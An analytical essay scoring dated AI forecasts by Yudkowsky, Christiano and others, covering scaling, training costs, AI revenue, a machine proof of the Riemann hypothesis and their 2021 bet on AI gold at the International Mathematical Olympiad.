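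He also told Fridman that he had expected a series of discoveries, including the transformer, ending with one that would produce something more clearly general (a listener copied the passage into *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*). Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably taken the GPT-3 design and used 20 times as much computing power, and the result was on the threshold of general intelligence, "neither here nor there". OpenAI hasn't published the real figure, but estimates by the research group Epoch AI imply a factor of about 70, which by Kaplan's curve cuts the loss by only about 19%. Caplan's exam gives an idea of how much such a cut can matter, since ChatGPT got a D on it and GPT-4 got an A.

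The listener took this as a sign that AI progress looked more like a slow takeoff than Yudkowsky had expected. That seems right and matches what Yudkowsky himself had said in September 2021.

His admission to Fridman is good evidence that he was wrong, since he had no reason to invent a mistake. It is weaker evidence of how wrong he was, because he said "back in the day" without giving a date, and nobody had written down where he thought the paradigm would stop. The 2021 statements at least show that his doubts were real and predated GPT-4.

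### Forecasts about particular abilities

Yudkowsky and Soares have also commented on what AI would or wouldn't be able to do. Bensinger doesn't seem to have published any dated forecast of this kind.

| Date | Who | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Yudkowsky | "pretty sure" that GPT-4 won't write science papers that are actually correct | Right |
| Autumn 2021 | Yudkowsky | "largely 'nope'" for GPT-5, if it is a GPT-3 with more layers and training | Can't be tested as stated |
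| Autumn 2021 | Yudkowsky | a surprise if people get such papers from "shallow" AI by any method within five years | The papers exist, but people dispute "shallow" |
| Autumn 2021 | Yudkowsky | a surprise if advanced mathematics is harder for AI than developing nanotechnology | Right |
| Late 2021 | Soares | good programming or theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" | Open |
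| Spring 2023 | Yudkowsky | more than 50% that GPT-5 doesn't end the world | Right |

The forecasts about science papers came from Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo, in which Yudkowsky asked himself what headline would prove him wrong. GPT-4 could write something that looked like a paper, but it couldn't do the research. GPT-5, released in August 2025, helped some mathematicians with parts of proofs, but OpenAI had trained it to reason, so it wasn't just GPT-3 with more layers.

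By the time the five years ended in autumn 2026, AI was producing correct papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI".

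Yudkowsky had hedged. He said that if this happened, he would ask whether the system had picked up enough shallow tricks to "add up to deep stuff", in which case it would no longer be shallow. His underlying claim was that an AI able to do original science had probably been trained "beyond the point of safe shallowness". Nobody has a test for shallowness, so the claim can't be scored. Defenders can say that today's models have become deep, while critics can say that he was wrong about what shallow systems can do.

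Ngo asked whether a narrow AI could produce papers that got good reviews. Yudkowsky said that this would prove little, because a program written by three MIT students had already got nonsense accepted. Ngo called this reasonable but said it made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently. Mathematics partly solves the problem, since a computer can check a proof regardless of how convincing it sounds.

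Another part of the conversation looks worse for Yudkowsky. He suspected that anything gradient descent could achieve without general intelligence would fall short of a "village idiot", which Ngo called a strong prediction. Yudkowsky later thought the village idiot was a bad example, and they talked instead about someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence. He said GPT-3 was far below such a person, who could learn to write better nonsense about economics if paid to practise for a year. That may have been true of GPT-3, but the models of 2026 are much better at science than a person at the 10th percentile, so either they have general intelligence or Yudkowsky set the limit too low. If they do have it, a method he doubted produced it, with some help from reinforcement learning.

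Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out like Go, in that AI could do it without deep thought. Yudkowsky had "the same sense", though he thought mathematics was perhaps less shallow than Go. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and was solving famous open problems by late 2026, and no AI has developed nanotechnology. Ngo said it first, so the prediction doesn't put Yudkowsky ahead of him. Another researcher, Steve Omohundro, who had joined the question session a little earlier, was bolder about timing. He noted that an early transformer could already prove 56% of the theorems in one library and expected similar systems soon to prove anything a mathematician could prove in a day. He also wrongly expected the field to leave large neural networks behind "pretty quickly".

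Soares's forecast is still open. He wrote that people had once called AGI distant because AI couldn't play Go or recognise pictures, and that nearly all of these barriers had fallen. People still named good programming and theorem proving, and he thought that once AI could do those well, AGI would be almost there. AI now has both abilities, so if Soares was right, AGI should arrive very soon. Several more years without it would show that he was wrong. There is already some evidence against him. Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met its standard for employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the important findings. The remaining gap is larger than Soares predicted, unless by "good" he meant better than what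 AI can do now.

Yudkowsky told Patel, almost in passing, that he put more than half of his probability on GPT-5 not ending the world. If he meant 51%, someone who had said 99% scored almost one bit better. If he meant 95%, the difference is only 0.06 of a bit. He also told Fridman, with a "maybe", that GPT-5 would be "more unambiguously a general intelligence". People still argued about it so much after the release that this seems to have been wrong.

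### Whether to count scaling as a miss

In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky didn't believe huge advances would come from "pure scaling of neural networks" and seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI instead. Pope thought in 2023 that Yudkowsky still didn't expect current methods to reach AGI, or to be reliable enough for a large economic contribution, but that he thought investment in AI might lead by chance to something that worked. Pope was "a lot more bullish" about those methods, and progress since then has supported his view. One LessWrong commenter went further, blaming a shared prejudice against neural networks at MIRI and LessWrong. The commenter thought this prejudice undermined much of the standard case for AI risk, because people had built that case with another kind of AI in mind.

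Defenders answer that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. They say his main objection was that nobody can see what a neural network is thinking, which makes it a terrible thing to trust with great power, and that he was wrong only about the timing. This is a good reply to people who say he declared neural networks useless, but it doesn't address what he told Fridman about how far one particular method would go, or his description of a final discovery that never came.

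The point that he updated in public is more persuasive. Well before GPT-4, he told Ngo that AI had advanced faster than he expected. In his exchanges with Christiano and Yudkowsky that autumn, he brought up evidence against his own position, which he called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He also noted that a program called EfficientZero had apparently learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, which he thought contradicted Christiano's view, though he warned that he hadn't been able to find out how many frames MuZero needed. People who admit mistakes deserve more trust afterwards, but the mistakes still count against their record.

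Yudkowsky's expectation about scaling was therefore a miss. He was wrong about the method, though the miss is not scored in bits. How much it should count against him depends on whom he is compared with. Amodei clearly did better, but Aaronson once told Yudkowsky that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away, and repeated it when Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief. Aaronson now says he goes over that mistake every day.

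## Growth, training costs and pay in the 2021 exchange with Christiano

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over several years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects a sudden one, in which the economy looks fairly normal until an AI kills everyone. They argued about this in a series of online chats in September 2021. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, because he was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people like him. But both of them forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so their forecasts mostly agreed until close to the end. For example, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them in less and less time, but he worried that somebody would collect the historical data and Christiano would extend the same trend. Christiano wanted to bet on numbers,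 since they would probably disagree about any given one. In the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky answers, "I don't think I know numbers." They made one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Yudkowsky did name three outcomes that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own.

| Outcome | Recent figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year | US median for software developers: about $133,000 (2024) | 75 times |
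| The world economy doubles within four years, before the world ends | Growth of about 3% a year, when doubling needs 19% | 6 times |
| Someone spends $10 trillion training one model | About $490 million for Grok 4 (2025) | 20,000 times |

None of these is close to happening, but that is only weak evidence against Christiano, because he never said they would happen by 2026. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in a later chat published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, where he said that the pay and training-cost outcomes gave Christiano ways to win but gave Yudkowsky none. He thought Christiano owed him a little for having named them, and he wanted Christiano to name some events that would make Christiano worry that Yudkowsky was right.

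### World growth

In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky commented on the essay almost line by line, and the two men published his comments along with the argument that followed. Yudkowsky's main expectation was that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The 5% was a guess, and Christiano looked up the figure and found it was 3–4%.

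Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait years for permission to sell it, and that AI that could build houses wouldn't help much where building them is illegal. He also argued that a nearly finished technology can have almost no effect. For example, having 95% of what it takes to make an artificial bacterium doesn't produce even 10% of the impact.

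Christiano replied that the growth would come from factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and he thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build them. He called a year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe "very likely". Yudkowsky said this was possible under his model but would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

In early 2022 Christiano proposed terms for a bet, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10%, all before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that automation was the cause, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. This is a lower bar than doubling, since the economy would need to grow by only about 46% over the four years (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

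Yudkowsky could hardly have collected on this bet. He would win if the world reached 2045 without such growth, but he didn't expect humanity to survive that long. Christiano suggested letting him win early, once there seemed to be too little time left for four years of growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But that would leave Yudkowsky very little time to enjoy the money, and he didn't expect to see such a year anyway. Christiano admitted that the arrangement was unsatisfying. He would have given a higher probability with a later deadline, but that would have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

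Christiano could have paid in advance, as Caplan did. But over 23 years even 3% interest would double the stake, so the bet would have been largely a loan. Christiano and Yudkowsky don't seem to have agreed on any version of the bet, and Yudkowsky gave no probability of his own.

Cotra credited Yudkowsky with a forecast of more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, and thought that somebody with such short timelines must disagree with ordinary forecasters about something before then. Bensinger later added a note to the transcript saying that Yudkowsky had never made this forecast and that it came from a misunderstanding. It should therefore not be counted among Yudkowsky's predictions.

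World economic growth has stayed ordinary so far. The International Monetary Fund put it at a little over 3% for 2025 and forecast similar growth for 2026. Yudkowsky expected this, but Christiano's forecast also allowed for it, and the four-year period in his forecast could start as late as 2041.

### Training costs

In September 2021, Yudkowsky said that if spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to think, weakly, that the world looked a little like Christiano's. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion was about 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, unless he was overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted it. Christiano would therefore gain log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits if it happened. Yudkowsky would gain much less if it never happened, for example only 0.3 bits if Christiano had given it 20% and Yudkowsky 1%.

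Christiano's estimate of about $10 trillion covered the entire effort to build transformative AI, including chip manufacturing, data centres and research, so he didn't quite hold the view that Yudkowsky was testing. In 2022 he said he didn't expect anyone to spend that much on a single model until after the world had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He thought they could bet on a weaker claim, that training runs would cost $1 billion, which he assumed he considered much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Neither gave a probability.

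Training costs have risen quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated about $490 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If costs kept growing at that rate from Grok 4's estimated cost, the largest run would pass $1 billion in 2026, $50 billion around the end of 2030 and $10 trillion around the end of 2036.

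Developers have probably spent more than $1 billion on training a single model, which favours Christiano, though nobody can say how many bits of evidence this provides. The projection to $10 trillion is much less certain. That is almost a tenth of the world's current annual output, and it is hard to see anyone spending that much on one model unless the economy first grows much faster, in which case Christiano would already have won the argument about growth.

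Whether the $50 billion threshold has been passed depends on what counts as the project. Yudkowsky first applied it to "AGI megaprojects", then later to money "invested in a model". No known training run has cost close to that much. But in January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Yudkowsky also said he would start to be surprised, though not very surprised, if more had been invested in AGI by the end of the world than in a single factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. An advanced chip factory costs roughly $20 billion.

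Yudkowsky was more definite about total spending. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected this to rise to something like trillions, mostly in the hope of future profits, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $650 billion of capital investment for that year, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. Much of that serves customers and isn't research, so the forecast hasn't come true yet. Still, someone who considered trillions nearly impossible should be much less sure now. This seems to be the strongest evidence for Christiano in the exchange.

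### Programmers' pay

The pay figure came from Cotra, who asked whether good people in hardware and software research would ever earn $20 million. Yudkowsky applied it to "ordinary fairly-good programmers" and later halved it to $10 million. The reasoning is presumably that people become extremely valuable if AI multiplies what they can do but can't replace them for years. If AI goes quickly from helping programmers to replacing everyone, their pay has no time to rise.

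A few people do earn this much. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, for about $250 million over four years. But Deitke was one of the most sought-after people in the field, and Yudkowsky was asking about ordinary programmers, whose pay is far below $10 million. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he too doubted many programmers would ever earn $10 million or more. Programmer pay is therefore a poor test of who is right, since neither of them expected it to reach that level.

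### Revenue from coding tools

Christiano thought the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano took that growth curve and he took "literally anything else but that".

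Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't work out how to score the bet. Christiano would win if income rose along a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier", but neither knew how to measure jumpiness. Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt a tool slowly even if its abilities improved suddenly. Yudkowsky worried that competition would hold companies' earnings far below the value of their products.

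Yudkowsky would probably have won the bet. Christiano's curve starts at $10 million in 2022 and reaches $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and Anysphere's Cursor were each bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year. Claude Code reached that rate about six months after its general release. Their combined revenue was at least 25 times the curve's figure for 2025, and reaching it from $10 million in three years requires almost sixfold growth every year. Yudkowsky had also said that, if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product such as Codex or romantic chatbots, and Codex was a good choice. But Christiano had qualified his numbers with "maybe", and Yudkowsky's side of the bet covered nearly every possible outcome, so a win would have been weak evidence of his foresight.

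AI companies' total revenue fits Christiano's general picture better. He said he would be shocked if a company spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent more than that. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end, and passed $30 billion in April 2026. That growth is extraordinarily fast, but the companies' spending also rose enormously. The AI industry as a whole has not stayed small. Christiano had said that if it did, this would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because his own forecast was that it would rise to "absurd levels quite fast".

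In the comments on the first transcript, Yudkowsky gave his "sheer impression" that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars had the freedom of the road. Christiano asked what that freedom meant and suggested using robot taxi revenue instead. Google's sister company Waymo gave about 14 million paid rides in 2025, worth nearly $300 million at around $20 each. The analytics firm Appfigures expected companion apps to take in about $120 million that year. Robot taxis were ahead on Christiano's measure, but they still operated only in certain cities, so Yudkowsky's original prediction remained unresolved.

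### Nvidia and sudden technical advances

Christiano's clearest miss was about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He thought it was selling them at ten times what they cost to make and couldn't keep that up. He predicted that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use TSMC as the comparison. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's profit margins also went up. Yudkowsky had said he had no counterprediction, so the result doesn't count in his favor, but it suggests that Christiano, who was willing to bet on any number, didn't always know much about the subject.

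They also disagreed about how much a single new idea could achieve. Christiano said he would be surprised, and more so each year, if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. He then looked at the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and found that the model seemed to have matched earlier English–German translation systems with about a hundredth of the computation. He conceded that this was evidence against him, but he didn't expect gains that big to continue as the field became more crowded, while Yudkowsky expected more of them.

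The best candidate since then is the training behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it improved results on some maths and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would. That favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because Christiano's rule was about ideas that took little work compared with everything already spent on the problem, and OpenAI was one of the biggest laboratories in the field when it released o1.

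### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky wanted at least one event before the end of the world that could count as evidence for his view. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought Christiano's view implied that big advances should come from an industry already making a lot of money, whereas a proof like this might make hardly any. On his own view, the proof could simply happen one day, and it might even impress Jeff Bezos enough that he would spend $50 billion on the next model, which would then end the world.

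Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Yudkowsky said he was nowhere near that, because he was confident mainly that the growth would not come, and researchers might never get around to this particular problem. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at "maybe 65%" with a fairly long time left and 40% with only about five years.

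AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while world growth was still around 3%. If we treat the two forecasts as being about the same event, Yudkowsky gains between log₂(0.40/0.33) ≈ 0.3 bits and log₂(0.65/0.33) ≈ 1 bit. The events weren't exactly the same, since one depended on growth and the other on the end of the world, but the difference was small for Yudkowsky because he expected little growth before the end. He also deserves some credit for choosing the problem. He had said he suspected it might "decouple" from the kind of AI that ends the world, and that he would like to be able to point to a proof while there was still a year or two left.

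Christiano had said at the time that a proof would not be that surprising, because it wasn't clear to him where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI could do. He was more worried about AI that looked very smart but added little value, which he said would be one sign that he was living in Yudkowsky's world. In late 2026 AI can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but its effect on world growth is still too small to see. Customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for it, so they presumably find it useful. Spending has so far moved in the direction Christiano predicted, but the growth he expected to follow has not arrived.

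## The bet on AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The 2021 exchange produced one bet, on whether an AI would earn a gold medal at the IMO by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%. They staked no money, and the winner would only get credit for the better forecast. In July 2025, two AI systems reached a gold-medal score.

The IMO is a mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants get 4.5 hours to write proofs for three problems, and a perfect score is 42 points. Problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are usually the hardest. The cutoff for gold changes from year to year, and roughly one contestant in twelve reaches it.

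### Where the 16% and the 8% came from

In autumn 2021 Yudkowsky told Christiano that he "would not be surprised at all" if a run of shocking headlines about machine theorem proving in 2023 led to AI gold in 2024. Christiano first thought gold was significantly more than five years away, and he put it below 4% by the end of 2025, as he recalled on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. When they published the exchange that November, a reader noted that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039, which looked like a good opportunity for Yudkowsky to out-forecast a lot of people at once. "Ha! Okay then," he replied. "My probability is at least 16%". He said he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

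The 16% was therefore twice the Metaculus figure. Yudkowsky later described his reaction to the 8% as "lol wut", and said he was not predicting whether Christiano's estimate was below 16%.

One reader wanted a bet on something Yudkowsky thought more likely than not. Yudkowsky answered that it would be very hard to find an event within five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano gave 25%. Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky spreads his probability more widely than Christiano does, so he gives a sudden leap in any particular field a higher probability without expecting one there. If so, Yudkowsky should occasionally win a long-shot bet and lose a little on most of the others.

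The Metaculus question was about the IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of researchers had set for AI in 2019. One condition of the challenge was that developers release their program publicly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as more than 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He suggested demonstrating it on past IMO problems that the AI had not trained on. Christiano didn't care about open source either, and dropped that condition.

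Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, then reviewed the exam papers from 2011 to 2020. He had assumed that gold usually takes five complete solutions out of six, and that a serious effort with modest progress in AI might solve 20–40% of the problems. He imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each paper. Gold looked out of reach on four and tough but possible on another four, and he could picture a machine getting it on the other two, from 2011 and 2015. He also found that he had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold.

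He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points for it whatever happened. He raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8% and kept the 4% for a harder event, an AI solving the single hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

This needed a rule for deciding which problem was the hardest. Christiano chose problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He thought machines could solve most geometry problems and some kinds of algebra problems by brute calculation. Combinatorics problems at this level tend to need an idea that the solver hasn't seen before, and he mainly believed that such problems would be very hard for machines. Gold was a noisy test of that belief, because an AI could try four contests and one of them might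 be easy.

### The terms published in 2022

Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that could prove some school-competition problems, including two from the IMO. He gave Yudkowsky a last chance to revise. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if AI won gold, and wrote that if so, Yudkowsky should name a higher number in advance, so that Christiano would earn correspondingly more credit if AI didn't win. After emailing him, Christiano said he was treating Yudkowsky's forecast as "16% flat". Fixing the number was useful because "at least 16%" would have let Yudkowsky's admirers claim afterwards that he had meant 40%.

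Nobody would gain anything from the bet if an AI won silver or bronze. Christiano thought this was much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%, and said it wouldn't change his views.

Several commenters on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought Christiano had put the probability of gold too low. One had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a competition that people consider harder. He argued that a geometry solver could often collect 14 points from two problems, and he gave better than even odds that AI could solve the IMO's easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. He thought a specialised program might score 35 on an exam like the one from 2015 while still being far from able to solve problem 6. Christiano called this quite plausible, but thought that in most years such a program would still face problems it couldn't solve.

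Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability even higher than 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. He guessed, though, that most AI academics would agree with Christiano.

Some people in deep learning did not expect it either. In 2021, Alexander Wei's PhD supervisor asked him to forecast AI's mathematical ability in July 2025. Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's gold-medal model, predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a test of competition problems much easier than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

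### One point short in 2024

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model suggests steps, and a search method descended from AlphaGo's tries them. DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems, reinforcing it whenever it found a valid proof, and kept training it during the contest on variations of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry by combining a language model with a program that deduces facts about a diagram. People translated the six problems into formal language before the systems worked on them.

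The result would not have counted for the bet even with one more point. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

Christiano's side forecast still stood after AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants managed. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under his rule the forecast depended on problem 3. The systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Christiano had written the rule because he expected machines to find some hard-looking algebra easy.

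A dispute about the Lean version of problem 6 also affected the later terms. The problem asks for the smallest number with a certain property, and a reader noticed that the formal statement contained the answer, 2, which would have been a big hint. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped grade the solutions, explained that the system had not been given the answer. It had generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list.

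### What would count in 2025

A Manifold market on the bet was to resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to guess what each would accept. Some thought a new model should count if it did well enough on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano told them on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

He then posted detailed criteria. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025, the first day of the contest, had solved enough problems to earn gold. Only complete solutions would count, even though human contestants get partial credit. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If a company didn't say how long its system had taken, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing power, Christiano would try to find out. If he couldn't,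 he would assume the system had gone over time.

He used "built" to mean that the software was written, the computers existed, and someone had already decided which version would make the attempt. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and announce whichever one won, but it could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if the system chose its final answer by itself. If the attempt was within a week of the contest, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt on whether it had adjusted anything after seeing the problems.

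The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. People could translate the problems for the AI, but the translation could not make them easier for a human, and the AI had to find any required answer itself. Christiano would also accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

Christiano was less sure about the deadline. His forecast was about an AI built before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky's said "by end of 2025", so an AI that solved the July problems in November would satisfy only Yudkowsky's wording. Christiano said he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory that way, but "it's not crazy", since they would just have been predicting different events. He thought he would have given 10% instead of 8% with an end-of-year deadline.

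Yudkowsky's wording was also ambiguous in a way that could have mattered more, because he had mentioned past IMO problems as a possible test. Christiano said that an attempt on any past contest at any time would have deserved a much higher probability. If Yudkowsky's 16% was for this easier event, his probability for gold at a live contest might have been lower. But Christiano's 2022 post stated the narrower version, and he exchanged emails with Yudkowsky about the figure, so it seems fair to hold both of them to that version.

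A trader asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on difficult cases. He answered on Manifold that it had been "a fairly noticeable debate", and that he expected the two bettors to work out how it had settled and hopefully write it up. The market's creator wrote that he would give them time to agree, but would accept one confirmation even if they didn't.

Traders had pushed the price above 80% in the months after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, but it had fallen back to 45% shortly before the contest. Publicly available models had done poorly on olympiad proofs that spring, and little time remained.

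### Two gold scores in July 2025

OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed to solve problem 6. The cutoff for gold was 35, so one point fewer would have earned silver. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

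Both systems read the problems as the students did and wrote their proofs in English within the time limit, without needing a formal language. DeepMind's system explored many possible solutions in parallel before settling on one. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that DeepMind also trained it on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI said its model was a general reasoning model that it had not built specially for the IMO.

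The two results differ in how well outsiders could check them. The IMO's coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs by the same standards as the students' and confirmed that the five solutions were complete and correct, but they did not inspect the system or how DeepMind had run it. OpenAI did not enter. Instead, it had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently, finalized the scores once all three agreed, and published the proofs.

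OpenAI's announcement also annoyed some people at the IMO. GDN Online reports that 2025 was the first year the contest officially coordinated with AI developers, and that it had asked them to wait until 28 July so that the students would get attention first. OpenAI, which wasn't part of that arrangement, said a board member had asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony. The timing doesn't affect the bet, but it explains why OpenAI's less official result came out first.

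Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, objected generally to comparisons between AI and students. He said a team of students who might normally miss bronze could reliably reach gold if they had several days, if their team leader rewrote the questions, or if the leader submitted only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless it had disclosed its methods beforehand. Christiano's criteria dealt with most of these tricks but relied on the companies to report their methods honestly. However, they required only one valid gold, and he had said in advance that he would trust a credible announcement.

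The price on Manifold jumped to 93% after OpenAI's post. One commenter thought this didn't yet meet the terms of the bet but was "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. Another later reported in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

### The score

With the logarithmic comparison used for other forecasts, Yudkowsky gains

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

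An AI won gold, which both men had called unlikely, and Yudkowsky gained 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky's expected gain, by his own 16%, was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits, and Christiano's, by his own 8%, was about 0.04 bits, so neither could have expected to learn much from the bet.

How good the 16% looks depends on who else was forecasting.

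| Forecast of AI gold by 2025 | Probability | Compared with Yudkowsky's 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first figure, autumn 2021 | below 4% | more than 2 bits worse |
| Metaculus, November 2021 | about 8% | about 1 bit worse |
| Christiano's final figure | 8% | 1 bit worse |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | 1.3 bits better |

The Metaculus figure is not quite comparable, because its question required open-source release, although some readers guessed that most of the forecasters hadn't noticed. The Manifold market was new, and one trader had bet its price down from 58%. But its traders had roughly the same information as Yudkowsky, and their forecast was much closer to the outcome. In early 2023 a LessWrong user went further and bet $500 at even odds that AI would win gold by 2026. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than those of a respected opponent and a respected forecasting site, but plenty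 of people who followed the subject would have done better than he did.

Christiano's original figure of under 4% would have scored at least one bit worse than his revised one. He raised it within the same week after looking at old exam papers, before seeing any new progress in AI. This research, which Yudkowsky did not do, moved Christiano's estimate in the right direction but not far enough.

Yudkowsky has no score on the hardest problem, because only Christiano gave a number. Christiano put 4% on an AI solving it, which didn't happen. Problem 6 was combinatorics in 2025, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and both models failed on it. Someone who had said 16% would have scored about 0.19 bits worse than he did. Christiano had also guessed in 2021 that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky, who was more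 open to AI leaping straight past human level, would say something like 50%. If Yudkowsky had agreed to that number, Christiano would have regained almost 0.7 bits from the five-out-of-six results. In July 2026 models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

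A commenter proposed a 5% shift in trust, or about 0.07 bits, instead of Christiano's doubling, which is one bit. The commenter also said the shift should be larger if AI won gold in 2022 than if it took until 2025, the last contest that counted. One bit is the right score for this one forecast. But a shift close to the commenter's seems more sensible for judging whose general picture of AI is right, since Yudkowsky got his number by doubling somebody else's.

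### What Christiano said a gold would change

Christiano had written down beforehand how a gold medal would change his mind. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that gold would suggest that AI's progress depends on where people choose to put their engineering effort, instead of following "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". He would also give more credit to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, because he thought he knew enough about the subject for his surprise to count as evidence.

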